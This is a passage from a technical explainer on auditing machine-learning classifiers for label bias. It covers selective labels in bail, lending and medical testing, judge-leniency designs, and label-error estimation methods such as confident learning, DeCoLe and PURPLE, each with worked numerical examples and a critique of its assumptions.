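| Age gap in callbacks doubled, random forest | −0.038 | 0.133 |
| Spanish much more common among the young, random forest | −0.08 | 0.145 |
| Spanish much more common among the young, neural network | −0.11 | 0.27 |

The random forest seems to favour older applicants slightly when measured against the original labels, but it favours younger ones when measured against the repaired labels. An auditor with only the original labels would conclude that the method had overcorrected, and might then adjust the classifier in the wrong direction.

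The last two rows add selection bias. Employers preferred applicants who spoke Spanish, and in the experiment speaking Spanish was unrelated to age. Sariola and colleagues removed résumés until 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish. Real applicant pools often contain such links between group and skill, and this one made the original labels even more misleading.

Training the random forest on repaired labels as well reduced the gap from 0.042 to 0.017 and lowered AUC by about one point.

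Randomisation provides strong evidence for the overall gap in callbacks, but the evidence about individual labels is much weaker. A random forest trained on the unaltered data had an AUC of only 0.576, not much better than chance, and a similar model picks the labels to change. The repair is also somewhat circular, because a younger applicant with a large τ tends to have a high predicted chance of a callback, and a similar classifier will probably predict a callback for that person too. The repair then adds a false positive for the young, whether or not age decided that callback.

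Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know the applicants' true quality, so they cannot confirm that the repaired labels are fair. Nobody can find out later, either, because these applicants do not exist and will never do the job. The researchers also tested only one dataset and one kind of discrimination, and they warn that the repair may introduce new biases through the labels it changes. (Repairing labels without an experiment is harder still, because the size of the gap is then unknown too.)

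### When the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees

Experiments with real people also face the problem of selective labels, which Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) and Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) studied in bail decisions. If D is 1 for a defendant whom the judge releases and 0 for one whom the judge detains, the record contains

Y = D × Y*

Y equals Y* for released defendants, but it is 0 for detained defendants regardless of what they would have done if released. An auditor who treats that 0 as good behaviour creates hidden positives, and one who drops the detained defendants is left with a group that a judge selected.

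Adjusting a classifier for fairness on the selected group may not make it fair to everyone. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that, under certain conditions, the adjusted classifier remains unfair to the same groups that the earlier decisions disadvantaged.

For example, suppose that 100 applicants in group A and 100 in group B would repay a loan. A bank lent to all 100 in A but only to the 50 with the highest scores in B. A developer then sets a cut-off score for each group so that the classifier accepts 80% of the known repayers, or 80 people in A and 40 in B. The other 50 in B scored lower than the ones the bank chose, so they fall below the cut-off. The true positive rate is 80% in A and 40% in B, although the audit finds 80% in both.

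Kallus and Zhou studied police stops in New York, where officers learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they stop that person. Adjusting for fairness on the recorded stops reproduced the injustices the stops were already notorious for. When data about the whole population are available, reweighting the recorded cases can correct the fairness metrics.

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) examined 7,414 personal loan applications to an Australian bank. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, so nobody knows how many of the other applicants would have defaulted. The researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from patterns in the data, which gave them an outcome for every applicant. Testing models only on funded applicants made the gap in predicted risk between disadvantaged and other areas look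 smaller than it was.

Their correction fills in missing outcomes with a model trained on the funded loans. It assumes that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, the funding decision was unrelated to whether they would repay. A loan officer who acts on something not in the file violates this assumption, as does a bail judge who acts on something learned from meeting the defendant.

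### Unequal testing in medicine

In medical records, a missing outcome usually looks like a negative one, because a patient who is never tested gets no diagnosis and is recorded as healthy. If doctors test one group less readily than another, selective labels become label bias. This could explain all 100 hidden positives in world 2 of the hospital example, if doctors tested every ill patient in group A but only 300 of the 400 in group B. An auditor should therefore ask for test orders as well as diagnoses, to separate patients who tested negative from those who were never tested.

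Random testing could distinguish world 1 from world 2. Suppose the hospital tested 140 of group B's 700 undiagnosed patients, chosen at random. It would find no ill patients in world 1 and about 20 ill patients in world 2. Multiplying 20 by five gives an estimate of 100 hidden positives, with a margin of error of about 36.

Randomisation can also be built into software. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models to predict the results of three common blood tests. They simulated an alert that advises doctors against ordering a test when the model is confident of the result. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital gets results only for the harder cases, and the model's AUC appears up to 20% lower than it is.

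They propose withholding a small random share of the alerts. If the system withholds 5%, each test result from a withheld alert counts 20 times, to represent itself and the 19 results that the hospital did not collect. In the simulations, this recovered the true AUC. Withholding fewer alerts makes the estimate less precise, because a few patients then have very large weights.

Corbin and colleagues did not compare groups, but an auditor could apply the same weights within each group. The method corrects only for tests that the alerts prevent. Doctors had ordered the test for every patient in the study's data, so the results do not cover patients whom no doctor thought of testing.

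### Using judges who differ in leniency

Courts can't reasonably release defendants at random to see what they do. But many courts assign judges to cases almost at random, and some judges release more people than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used this variation to test an algorithm on 595,186 New York City cases that 268 judges handled between 2008 and 2013.

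Here Y* is 1 if a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime after release, which the researchers call pretrial misconduct. They trained an algorithm to predict it from data on released defendants, leaving out race, ethnicity and gender. The algorithm recommends release (T = 1) for the 73% of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, which matches the judges' overall release rate.

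The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithm treats Black and white defendants equally when they would behave in the same way. This involves two rates for each group g:

δ₀(g) = P(T = 1 | Y* = 0, G = g)

δ₁(g) = P(T = 1 | Y* = 1, G = g)

These are the shares recommended for release among people who would not commit misconduct and among people who would. The measure of discrimination is a weighted average of the two racial gaps:

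Δ = (1 − μ̄) × [δ₀(white) − δ₀(Black)] + μ̄ × [δ₁(white) − δ₁(Black)]

where μ̄ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released.

**Step 1: reduce the problem to four unknown numbers.** Let μ be the share of a group who would commit misconduct, and let ρ be the share who would commit misconduct and also have a recommendation for release. Then:

δ₁ = ρ/μ

δ₀ = (P(T = 1) − ρ)/(1 − μ)

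The algorithm can score everyone, so P(T = 1) is known for both white and Black defendants. The only unknowns are μ and ρ for each group, and estimating them doesn't require knowing what any particular detained person would have done.

**Step 2: estimate μ from the judges.** If one judge released everyone, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be μ, because random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of people. No judge does this, so the researchers extrapolate from the lenient ones. Suppose that judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of a group see misconduct in 24%, 28% and 32% of the people they release. A straight line through these points reaches 36% at a release rate of 100%.

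In the third step, the researchers estimate ρ in the same way, but instead of the misconduct rate, they extrapolate the share of released defendants who committed misconduct and whom the algorithm would also have released.

**Step 4: Calculating Δ.** The first two rows of the table are the published estimates. The other rows are calculated from those estimates, the overall release rate, and the published gap in recommendations.

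| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and recommended for release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended for release | 78% | 68% |
| Recommended, among those who would not commit misconduct (δ₀) | 85% | 83% |
| Recommended, among those who would (δ₁) | 65% | 49% |

The algorithm recommends release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among people with the same potential for misconduct, the difference is 7.9 points, or 76% of the total. Most of this 7.9-point difference comes from the last row, where the algorithm is more lenient towards white defendants who would go on to commit misconduct. The small gap in δ₀ is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A simpler prediction model gave a similar difference of 6.7 points.

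When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants and made no correction, their estimate was 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect on this audit. One likely reason is that New York judges released nearly three-quarters of defendants, whereas the Australian bank funded fewer than half of its applicants.

### What the judge method assumes

The estimates depend on random assignment, on how judges influence defendants, and on the shape of the extrapolation. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) report that New York rotates judges through day and night shifts, and that most defendants see whichever judge is on duty soon after their arrest. Within the same court and period, lenient and strict judges had defendants with similar characteristics. The statistical test did not reject random assignment, though it came closer for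 Black defendants (p = 0.10) than for white defendants (p = 0.30).

The method also assumes that a judge affects misconduct only by deciding whether to release someone. A judge who frightened defendants into attending court would break this assumption. Arnold and colleagues call it "fundamentally untestable" but consider it reasonable because bail judges make only one decision in a case and the outcome follows fairly soon.

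The extrapolation is easier to examine. In the example above, the most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 32% of those 90, or 28.8 people, commit misconduct. The 10 they detain could add between 0 and 10 more, so the true rate is between 28.8% and 38.8%. The straight line gives 36%. In New York some judges release 85% or more of their defendants, so the line has to be extended a moderate distance, but another curve through the same points would give a different answer.

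Even if all these assumptions hold, the method recovers missing labels but does not correct wrong ones. Misconduct includes arrest for a new crime, so if police are more likely to arrest Black defendants for the same acts, μ will be too high for them. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that differences in measured risk may reflect the over-policing of Black neighbourhoods. They take those differences as given and isolate what happens at the bail decision.

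Δ also includes the gaps that even an accurate score produces when groups differ in risk. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count these gaps as discrimination, because American law on disparate impact concerns the effects of a practice. An auditor looking for model bias should not attribute all 7.9 points to a fault in the algorithm.

### Bias in the judges and in the algorithm's inputs

The method can also measure bias in the judges' own decisions, which could become the labels for a tool that imitates them. This is simpler because only μ has to be extrapolated for each group. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same court and period. By the researchers' most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points remained among people with the same potential for misconduct, and 87% of judges treated the two groups unequally. A tool trained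 on these decisions would have label bias even if it copied the judges perfectly.

Adjusting for criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2 points by about a sixth. As with COMPAS, the smaller figure may not be more accurate, because criminal records may reflect earlier discrimination.

In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), the same team traced an algorithm's disparity to its inputs. For a risk score that adds up weighted inputs, the racial gap among people with the same Y* is

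Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ_Kβ_K

where β is the weight on an input and Γ is the racial difference in that input among people with the same Y*. (Here a positive Δ means higher risk scores for Black defendants.) Prior felony convictions, for example, were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the algorithm gave them a positive weight. Nearly every input pushed in the same direction. Together they made Black defendants' risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher.

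The researchers then corrected the algorithm for selective labels without changing anything else. Its average squared error fell by about 12.5%, but the racial gap barely changed. In these data, the missing outcomes mainly reduced accuracy, and the disparity came from the inputs.

### Outcome tests

An outcome test is a simpler way to look for bias in past decisions. It compares how often approved people in each group went on to succeed. If a bank's borrowers in group B repay more often than those in group A, the bank may have held group B to a higher standard. The test needs outcomes only for approved applicants, so it can be run despite selective labels.

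The weakness is that the test compares averages, whereas bias affects people near the cut-off. Suppose the bank knows each applicant's chance of repaying.

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 20 |
| 86% | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 |

If the bank lends to everyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying, 87.5% of borrowers in A and 84.5% in B repay. The bank has treated everyone alike, but the test suggests that it was too lenient towards B. If the bank instead raises the minimum to 85% for group B only, it turns down 80 people in B while lending to 100 people in A with the same chance of repaying. Now 87.5% of borrowers in each group repay, so the test finds no bias.

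Newer tests focus on people at the margin. Arnold and colleagues describe a 2018 test by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang that uses randomly assigned bail judges. In the earlier figures, 16.8 of every 100 defendants commit misconduct when judges release 70, and 22.4 do when judges release 80. The 10 extra people account for 5.6 cases, so their misconduct rate is 56%. If that rate were 56% for Black defendants and 70% for white defendants, judges would be accepting more risk from white defendants.

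The usual version assumes that a lenient judge releases everyone whom a stricter judge would release. This assumption fails when judges disagree about which defendants are dangerous. Marx applies a similar test to police stops using a weaker assumption.

Marginal tests can detect prejudice and mistaken stereotypes in borderline cases, but not accurate statistical discrimination, which means treating people differently because their group does predict risk. They also do not measure the total disparity. Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both prejudice and statistical discrimination among New York judges, so a marginal test alone would have missed part of the problem.

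### What each design costs

A résumé experiment requires thousands of fictitious applications, which take up employers' time. The method suits decisions made on paper, and in hiring it usually measures only whether applicants get a callback. Researchers cannot use it to study bail hearings because they cannot send fictitious defendants to court.

An experiment that makes applicants alike can also miss an unfair requirement. The Duke Power Company, whose case reached the US Supreme Court in 1971, required a high school diploma for promotion. This excluded many Black employees, although a diploma had little to do with how well they did the job. Researchers who gave every fictitious candidate a diploma would have found equal treatment.

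The judge method costs little to run on existing records, but it needs a lot of them. Arnold and colleagues began with 1,458,056 arraignments and kept 41% after making exclusions such as cases that ended at the first hearing and cases from courts with too few to compare. The decision makers must receive cases roughly at random, differ in leniency, and approve enough people for the extrapolation to be credible. The method could apply to some benefit examiners, doctors and child welfare investigators. It does not work where clients choose their decision maker or managers send the hardest cases to the most experienced staff.

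Random withholding or random testing gives the clearest evidence about missing outcomes, but it requires people to accept decisions made by chance. That is easy to justify for an extra blood test but very hard for bail. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject, though it would see more defaults.

Automation can remove the variation that the judge method relies on. If a bank replaces 50 loan officers with one model and one cut-off, it no longer has lenient and strict officers to compare. Arnold and colleagues suggest that unplanned changes in policy or prices could sometimes provide this variation instead. A bank that wants to audit its model later would do better to analyse the officers' decisions before it switches, or to keep a small random element in the new system.

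## Estimating label errors from the data themselves

Most auditors have only one file of features, groups, recorded labels and predictions, and cannot send out fictitious applications or study judges who receive cases at random. Several methods estimate the group error rates of the labels, m and f, from such a file. Because the same records fit many combinations of illness and missed diagnoses, each method has to add an assumption, and the accuracy of its estimate depends on that assumption.

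### Confident learning

Suppose a patient has no diagnosis, but a model trained on other patients gives this one a very high chance of having one. Either the patient is an exception or the record is wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, built a general method on this idea. For a yes-or-no label, it works as follows:

1. Divide the data into parts (the researchers used four). Train a model on all but one part to predict the recorded label, then apply it to the part left out. Repeat until every case has a probability from a model that never saw that case's label.
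2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for positives is the average predicted probability of a positive label among cases recorded as positive. The threshold for negatives is the matching average for negatives.
3. Assign a case to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches both, choose the more probable class. If it reaches neither, leave the case out.
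4. Flag every case whose assigned class differs from its recorded label.
5. Count the cases in a table of recorded label against assigned class, and scale each row to the total number of cases with that recorded label. The result estimates how often each combination of Y and Y* occurs, which gives m and f.

Using averages as thresholds compensates for an overconfident model. If the model's probabilities for one class are too high, the threshold for that class rises too.

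In World 2 of the hospital example, the method works best if all 400 ill patients in group B have the same symptoms and none of the 600 healthy patients has them. Doctors diagnosed 300 of the 400, so a good model gives everyone with the symptoms a 0.75 chance of a diagnosis and everyone else no chance. The threshold for positives is therefore 0.75, and the 100 undiagnosed patients with the symptoms reach it. The method flags exactly these 100 hidden positives and estimates m at 100/400, or 25%.

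Now suppose the notes are accurate, as in world 1, and only three-quarters of the people with these symptoms have the illness. The file still shows 400 people with the symptoms and 300 diagnoses. The method again flags 100 patients and estimates m at 25%, but these patients don't have the illness, and the true value of m is zero.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every label error under conditions that exclude the second case. The chance of a wrong label must depend only on the true class, and an ideal model would give every member of a true class the same probability. A real model's predicted probabilities can differ from the ideal ones in every case, as long as each stays on the correct side of the threshold. In the paper's example, the ideal probability of the label "dog" for a photograph of a dog is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.8, so a prediction can be almost 0.1 too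 low without affecting the result.

These conditions suit photographs, because a person looking at a picture of a dog can nearly always tell that it is not a fox. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the method estimated that 645 images of missiles had the label of a broader class, "projectile". Doctors can seldom make a diagnosis from symptoms with such certainty, and no one can tell from a defendant's file whether that person will reoffend. Applied to COMPAS data, the method would treat many cases of unexpected behaviour as label errors.

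### A separate model for each group

If the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, every group has the same m and f, so ordinary confident learning assumes that there is no label bias. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, removed this restriction. Their version, DeCoLe, trains a separate model for each group and calculates two thresholds from its out-of-sample probabilities:

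L_g = average predicted probability of a positive label among group g's recorded positives

U_g = average predicted probability of a positive label among group g's recorded negatives

DeCoLe removes a recorded negative if its predicted probability of being positive is at least L_g, and a recorded positive if that probability is at most U_g, where L_g and U_g are thresholds for group g. If L is 0.7 in group A and 0.5 in group B, an undiagnosed patient with a probability of 0.6 is a suspected hidden positive in B but not in A. Within each group, label errors must still depend only on the true class.

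The researchers first tested DeCoLe on 10,000 artificial cases. In the minority group, 40% of true positives had a negative label. In the majority group, 20% of true negatives had a positive label. The other two error rates were 5%, and the features that distinguished positives from negatives differed between the groups. Ordinary confident learning mostly learned the majority's pattern and removed many correct positive labels from the minority. This left a larger share of the minority's true positives with a negative label than removing cases at random would have. DeCoLe found more of the wrong labels in both groups and removed fewer correct ones.

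Li and colleagues then used a collection of online posts that each had two labels. The recorded label came from one survey question about whether the post was hate speech. The better label combined ratings on eight dimensions, such as whether the post humiliated people or incited violence, and left out inconsistent raters. They treated this second label as the truth and examined posts aimed at young adults and at seniors. DeCoLe found a larger share of the wrong labels than ordinary confident learning did, with about the same precision, and left fewer hate speech posts labeled harmless in both groups.

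This is better evidence than an artificial dataset, because the errors occurred naturally. But the second label is still a human judgement. The test also grouped posts by who they targeted, so it does not cover the bias against writers of African American English that the paper gives as a reason for the method.

DeCoLe can still flag correct labels as wrong when they are hard to predict. If an illness is harder to predict from symptoms in group B, the method may flag more labels as wrong there even when the notes are perfect. An auditor should not delete the flagged cases from the test data. A model's prediction differed from the label in each of them, so deleting them would also remove many of the classifier's apparent mistakes.

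### Errors that the model learns

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* shows that a model cannot flag a wrong label if it has learned to make the same mistake. The paper adapts confident learning to outlines drawn on images and tests it on face photographs, with the outlines shrunk for some of the women but none of the men.

To estimate the label error rate for each image, they divide the number of pixels where the model confidently disagrees with the recorded outline by the number of pixels inside either the recorded outline or the model's own. They then average these rates over the images in each group. The calculation uses no clean labels.

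With no shrunken outlines, the estimated error rate for women was 3.1% of pixels. It rose to 9.3% when the researchers shrank a quarter of the women's outlines and to 15.0% when they shrank half, while the men's rate stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. With half shrunk, the method also showed that the women's recorded outlines were too small, by a net 6.1% of the outlined area. The audit had therefore identified the affected group and the kind of mistake, but a share of pixels does not estimate how many outlines are wrong.

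When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the ratio between the groups' error rates fell and the net shortfall dropped to 2.9%. The model had no correct outlines of women to learn from, so it learned to draw them too small. The paper warns that the method therefore underestimates severe bias, and recommends treating its results as signs of possible label bias.

The method also performed poorly on less artificial data. On photographs of skin lesions, the estimated error rate was 27.2% for darker skin and 13.9% for lighter skin before the researchers changed any outlines. Either worse outlines or harder-to-read images could explain the gap. On pictures of cells, where the corruption affected only about 4% of pixels, the estimated rate for the affected group barely changed, from 10.1% to 9.9%.

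The hospital could have the same problem. If doctors recognise the illness from chest pain but not from tiredness, confident learning will find the undiagnosed patients with chest pain and miss those with tiredness.

Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, start from the model's mistakes on test data and look for the training cases that caused them. For a training case j and a misclassified test case k, they calculate

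influence of j on k = −∇L(k)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(j)

L is the penalty for a wrong prediction, ∇L describes how that penalty changes with the model's parameters, and H contains the second derivatives of the average penalty. If the value is positive, giving case j more weight would worsen the prediction for k. The method averages these values over all misclassified test cases and flags the training cases with the highest averages.

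In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers relabelled 20% of the nines as fours. One cut-off flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative, and the wrong labels again tended to have higher influence. But they changed only the training labels, so they could trust the test labels to show which predictions were wrong. An auditor whose test labels have the same bias would start by misjudging which predictions were wrong. The group with biased labels was also a whole class of digit or disease, so the experiments do not show how well the method compares groups such as women and men.

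### Assuming that the true labels are fair

Other methods treat the true label as an unobserved quantity and assume something about how it relates to the groups. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion the developer has chosen. They also assume that whoever recorded the labels tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as their level of bias allows. (Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing probabilities.)

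If the criterion is demographic parity and each person belongs to one group, these assumptions give a simple relationship:

P(Y* = 1 | x, g) / P(Y* = 0 | x, g) = w_g × P(Y = 1 | x, g) / P(Y = 0 | x, g)

The true odds of a positive are the recorded odds multiplied by a number, w_g, that is the same for everyone in the group. The algorithm searches for that number:

1. Train a classifier with equal weight on every case.
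2. Compare the share of each protected group that the classifier flags with the share it flags overall.
3. If it flags too few people in a group, put more weight on the group's recorded positives and less on its recorded negatives. If it flags too many, do the reverse.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, apart from a change in how often each kind of person appears. Their algorithm never changes a label, which they consider an advantage because the law may treat changed labels as falsified data.

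The result depends heavily on the assumption, as the hospital's figures show. A model that uses only a patient's group predicts a 40% chance of a diagnosis in A and 30% in B. If the developer lists only B as a protected group, the algorithm multiplies B's odds by 1.56, which raises its rate to 40%. If the developer lists both groups, the algorithm raises B's rate and lowers A's until both are about 35%. Both results are wrong in world 1, where the groups really differ, but the classifier satisfies demographic parity either way.

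The benchmark results cannot show whether the method corrects biased labels. On COMPAS data, it reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.20 to 0.02, while the error rate rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. The researchers measured error against the recorded outcomes, so the rate could rise either because the model corrected biased records or because it got accurate ones wrong.

Their test on handwritten digits did have true labels. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2, then required the classifier to predict 2 for 10% of images, the correct share. Its accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training on the altered labels and 97.9% for training on the true ones. The method worked well because the researchers gave it the true base rate, which the hospital's auditor does not know.

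### Auditing with inferred labels

In *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, Anchlia and Choi use a model of the unobserved true label to correct the audit. The model assumes that the true label is independent of the group, so the groups have equal base rates. It also assumes that the recorded label depends only on the true label and the group. The model then estimates q, the probability that a person is truly positive given their features, group and recorded label.

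An auditor can use q to draw a true label at random for each person, or mark everyone with q of at least 0.5 as positive. A third option keeps the probabilities and calculates each group's true positive rate as

TPR* = sum of q over flagged people / sum of q over all people

The paper illustrates the problem with two groups of 100 people, each with 40 true positives. A classifier flags 30 of the 40 in each group. But according to the recorded labels, it flags 35 of 55 positives in the first group and 20 of 40 in the second, so its true positive rates appear to be 64% and 50%.

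In the first group, q is 0.86 for the 35 flagged people recorded as positive, 0.5 for the 20 unflagged people recorded as positive, and 0 for everyone else. The corrected rate is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, and the same calculation gives 75% for the second group. (The paper says this classifier satisfies equalised odds, but its true false positive rates are 40/60 and 10/60.)

The next table shows the gap in true positive rates between groups, measured with each set of labels, in a test on synthetic data with known true labels. The inferred labels are drawn at random from q.

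| Classifier | True labels | Recorded labels | Inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true labels | 0.197 | 0.041 | 0.174 |
| Trained on recorded labels | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.490 |
| Trained with an equalised odds constraint | 0.094 | 0.090 | 0.093 |
| Reweighted with Jiang and Nachum's method | 0.052 | 0.020 | 0.047 |

The recorded labels always understate the gap, most seriously for the classifier trained on true labels. The inferred labels always give a closer estimate. Weighting by q gives similar results, except for the classifier with the constraint, where the weighted estimate of 0.079 is worse than the one from the recorded labels.

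The synthetic data came from the same earlier work as the model, so they may suit its assumptions unusually well. Anchlia and Choi also report that the inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98% of people in COMPAS and 97% in the Adult income data, neither of which has true labels. These match rates show that the model changed few labels but not whether the changes were correct, although Anchlia and Choi take them as a reason for confidence.

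### Comparing groups at the same symptoms

Relative prevalence estimation allows the groups to have different base rates. It compares people from different groups who have the same features. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson, in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, call their version PURPLE. It rests on three assumptions:

- The records contain no false positives.
- Within each group, every true positive has the same chance of getting recorded, 1 − m_g.
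- People with the same features x have the same true risk whatever their group.

Together these give

P(Y = 1 | x, g) = P(Y* = 1 | x) × (1 − m_g)

Dividing the equation for group B by the one for group A removes the unknown risk and leaves (1 − m_B)/(1 − m_A), the ratio of the recording rates. It should be the same for every x, as it is here:

| Symptoms | Recorded as ill in A | Recorded as ill in B | Ratio of B to A |
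|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 40% | 30% | 0.75 |
| Mild | 10% | 7.5% | 0.75 |

Under the three assumptions, the share of true cases that doctors record in B is 0.75 times the share they record in A. The data do not determine the two shares. Doctors might record all of A's cases and 75% of B's, which would make the true risks 40% and 10%. Or they might record 80% and 60%, which would make the true risks 50% and 12.5%.

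The ratio between the risks of illness for people with strong and mild symptoms is enough to compare the groups. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people in A have strong symptoms, as do 600 of 1,000 in B, and the rest have mild ones. The records list 250 ill people in A and 210 in B, so A seems to have more illness. If the risk in both groups is 40% with strong symptoms and 10% with mild ones, the true numbers are 250 in A and 280 in B. If the risks are 50% and 12.5%, the numbers are 312.5 and 350. The ratio between the risks is 4 to 1 in both cases, and B has 1.12 times as much illness as A.

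But the same table could come from perfect records. Suppose people in B really have 0.75 times the risk of people in A with the same symptoms, so that 30% and 7.5% of them are ill, and doctors diagnose every case. The true numbers are then 250 and 210. PURPLE would fit these data perfectly, but its estimates would imply missed diagnoses that do not exist. Shanmugam and colleagues show algebraically that if the risks differ by a constant factor, the model absorbs that factor into its estimates of the recording rates.

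They draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same algebra. If the group with more illness overall also has a higher risk at any given set of symptoms, PURPLE gives a lower bound on how much more illness that group has. They add that if the method finds one group worse affected, that group really is. The bound is correct, but the claim about direction does not follow from it. In the example with perfect records, A has 1.19 times as much illness as B and a higher risk at the same symptoms, so the condition holds. PURPLE estimates the ratio at 0.89, which is below 1.19 but identifies the wrong group as worse affected.

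### What can be checked, and what PURPLE found

Shanmugam and colleagues propose two checks on PURPLE's assumptions. An auditor can compare PURPLE with a more flexible model that lets the effect of each symptom differ between groups. If the flexible model predicts the recorded labels of new patients better, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, if B's recorded rates had been 30% and 9%, the ratios would have been 0.75 and 0.90, and no single recording rate could have produced both. The auditor can also check that PURPLE's predictions of the recorded label are equally well calibrated in each group. Neither check can detect a real difference in risk between groups if the difference is proportionally the same for all symptoms, because PURPLE fits those data perfectly.

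In simulations with the symptoms of real hospital patients, PURPLE estimated the relative prevalence accurately, while some other methods gave more than four times the true value. The researchers simulated the disease so that patients with the same symptoms had the same risk, which is PURPLE's main assumption. The test therefore shows that PURPLE works when that assumption is true.

They then applied PURPLE to violence by partners, which doctors correctly diagnose in only about a quarter of cases. They used records of women's visits to American emergency departments. PURPLE estimated that such violence was 2.4 times as common among patients with Medicaid as among other patients in a national dataset, and 2.7 times as common in a Boston hospital. The estimated rate also fell as the income of the patient's area rose, a trend that earlier research had repeatedly found. The uncorrected diagnoses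 showed no consistent trend with income. The agreement with earlier research is useful outside evidence that doctors miss more cases among poorer women, but it does not show that the individual estimates are accurate.

An earlier version, *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions* (Shanmugam and Pierson, 2021), included a partial check on individual labels. It used about 448,000 online comments, which were labeled toxic if most annotators said so. Among comments labeled harmless, the 10% that PURPLE rated most likely to be toxic had received more votes for "toxic" than the rest, so the method had found doubtful labels. But the votes came from the same annotators as the labels, so the check could not expose a bias they all shared.

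### Using an estimated error rate in the audit

Suppose one of these methods estimates that doctors missed 50 ill people in group B of the hospital example, so m is 50/350, or 14%. DeCoLe and PURPLE both assume that the records miss true positives at random within a group. If the records also contain no false positives, the classifier should have flagged 80% of the missed patients too, and B's true positive rate stays at 0.80.

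The false positive rates, which the audit had reported as equal, now differ. The classifier flagged 70 people without a diagnosis, and 40 of them would be hidden positives. That leaves 30 false alarms among 650 healthy people, or 4.6%, compared with 10% in group A.

The same calculation can reveal a bad estimate. An estimate of 25% for m would imply 100 hidden positives in B, of whom the classifier should have flagged about 80. It flagged only 70 people without a diagnosis, so the estimate and the assumption of random misses cannot both be right.

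### Assumptions that already contain the answer

| Method | Main assumption | What it estimates | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Features separate the true classes, and errors depend only on the true class | Likely wrong labels and overall error rates | A check of flagged cases finds correct labels; learned errors stay hidden |
| DeCoLe | The same, within each group | Likely wrong labels and each group's m and f | The same; a harder prediction problem in one group can look like label bias |
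| Jiang and Nachum's reweighting | True labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion | Weights that imitate training on true labels | Usually not at all, because the classifier is trained to satisfy the criterion |
| Anchlia and Choi's model | True label is independent of group | Each person's chance of being truly positive | Perhaps a poor fit to the records; a real difference in base rates can look like label bias |
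| PURPLE | Equal risk at equal features, and a constant recording rate in each group | Ratios of recording rates and of true base rates | A more flexible model fits better, unless the real difference is proportional |

An auditor cannot find out whether two groups really differ by using a method that assumes they don't. Anchlia and Choi's model assumes this for whole groups, as does Jiang and Nachum's method when the criterion is demographic parity. PURPLE assumes that the groups don't differ among people with the same features. When a real difference is recorded accurately, each of these methods can mistake it for biased recording. Confident learning and DeCoLe don't assume that the groups are equal, but they can mistake an unpredictable outcome for a badly recorded one.

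The assumptions can still be reasonable when other evidence supports them. In the résumé experiment, the researchers made age independent of qualifications, so base rates were equal by design. A survey that gave everyone a blood test could show whether people with the same symptoms have the same risk in both groups. Shanmugam and colleagues limited their analysis to adult women partly because the same injuries may not imply the same risk of partner violence in men. If a developer instead assumes equality for moral reasons, the weights are not evidence of how many labels are wrong.

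Where the outside evidence is imprecise, the auditor can replace the assumption of equal risk with a range. The ratio of B's recorded rate to A's at the same symptoms, 0.75 in the earlier table, is the ratio of their true risks multiplied by the ratio of their recording rates. If blood tests suggest that B's true risk is between 0.9 and 1.1 times A's at the same symptoms, doctors record illness in B between 0.83 and 0.68 times as often as in A, and the finding of label bias still holds. If B's true risk could be as low as 0.75 times A's, there may be no label bias.

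## Choosing a remedy and reporting the finding

If the evidence suggests that the records are biased, the best remedy is a better label, as in the health-cost algorithm. Often no better label is available, and the developer must train on the biased one and try to limit its effects. The developer could constrain the classifier to treat the groups alike, collect more data or remove some of the inputs. Each of these can help or do harm, depending on how the records are biased.

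### How a constraint can make a classifier more accurate

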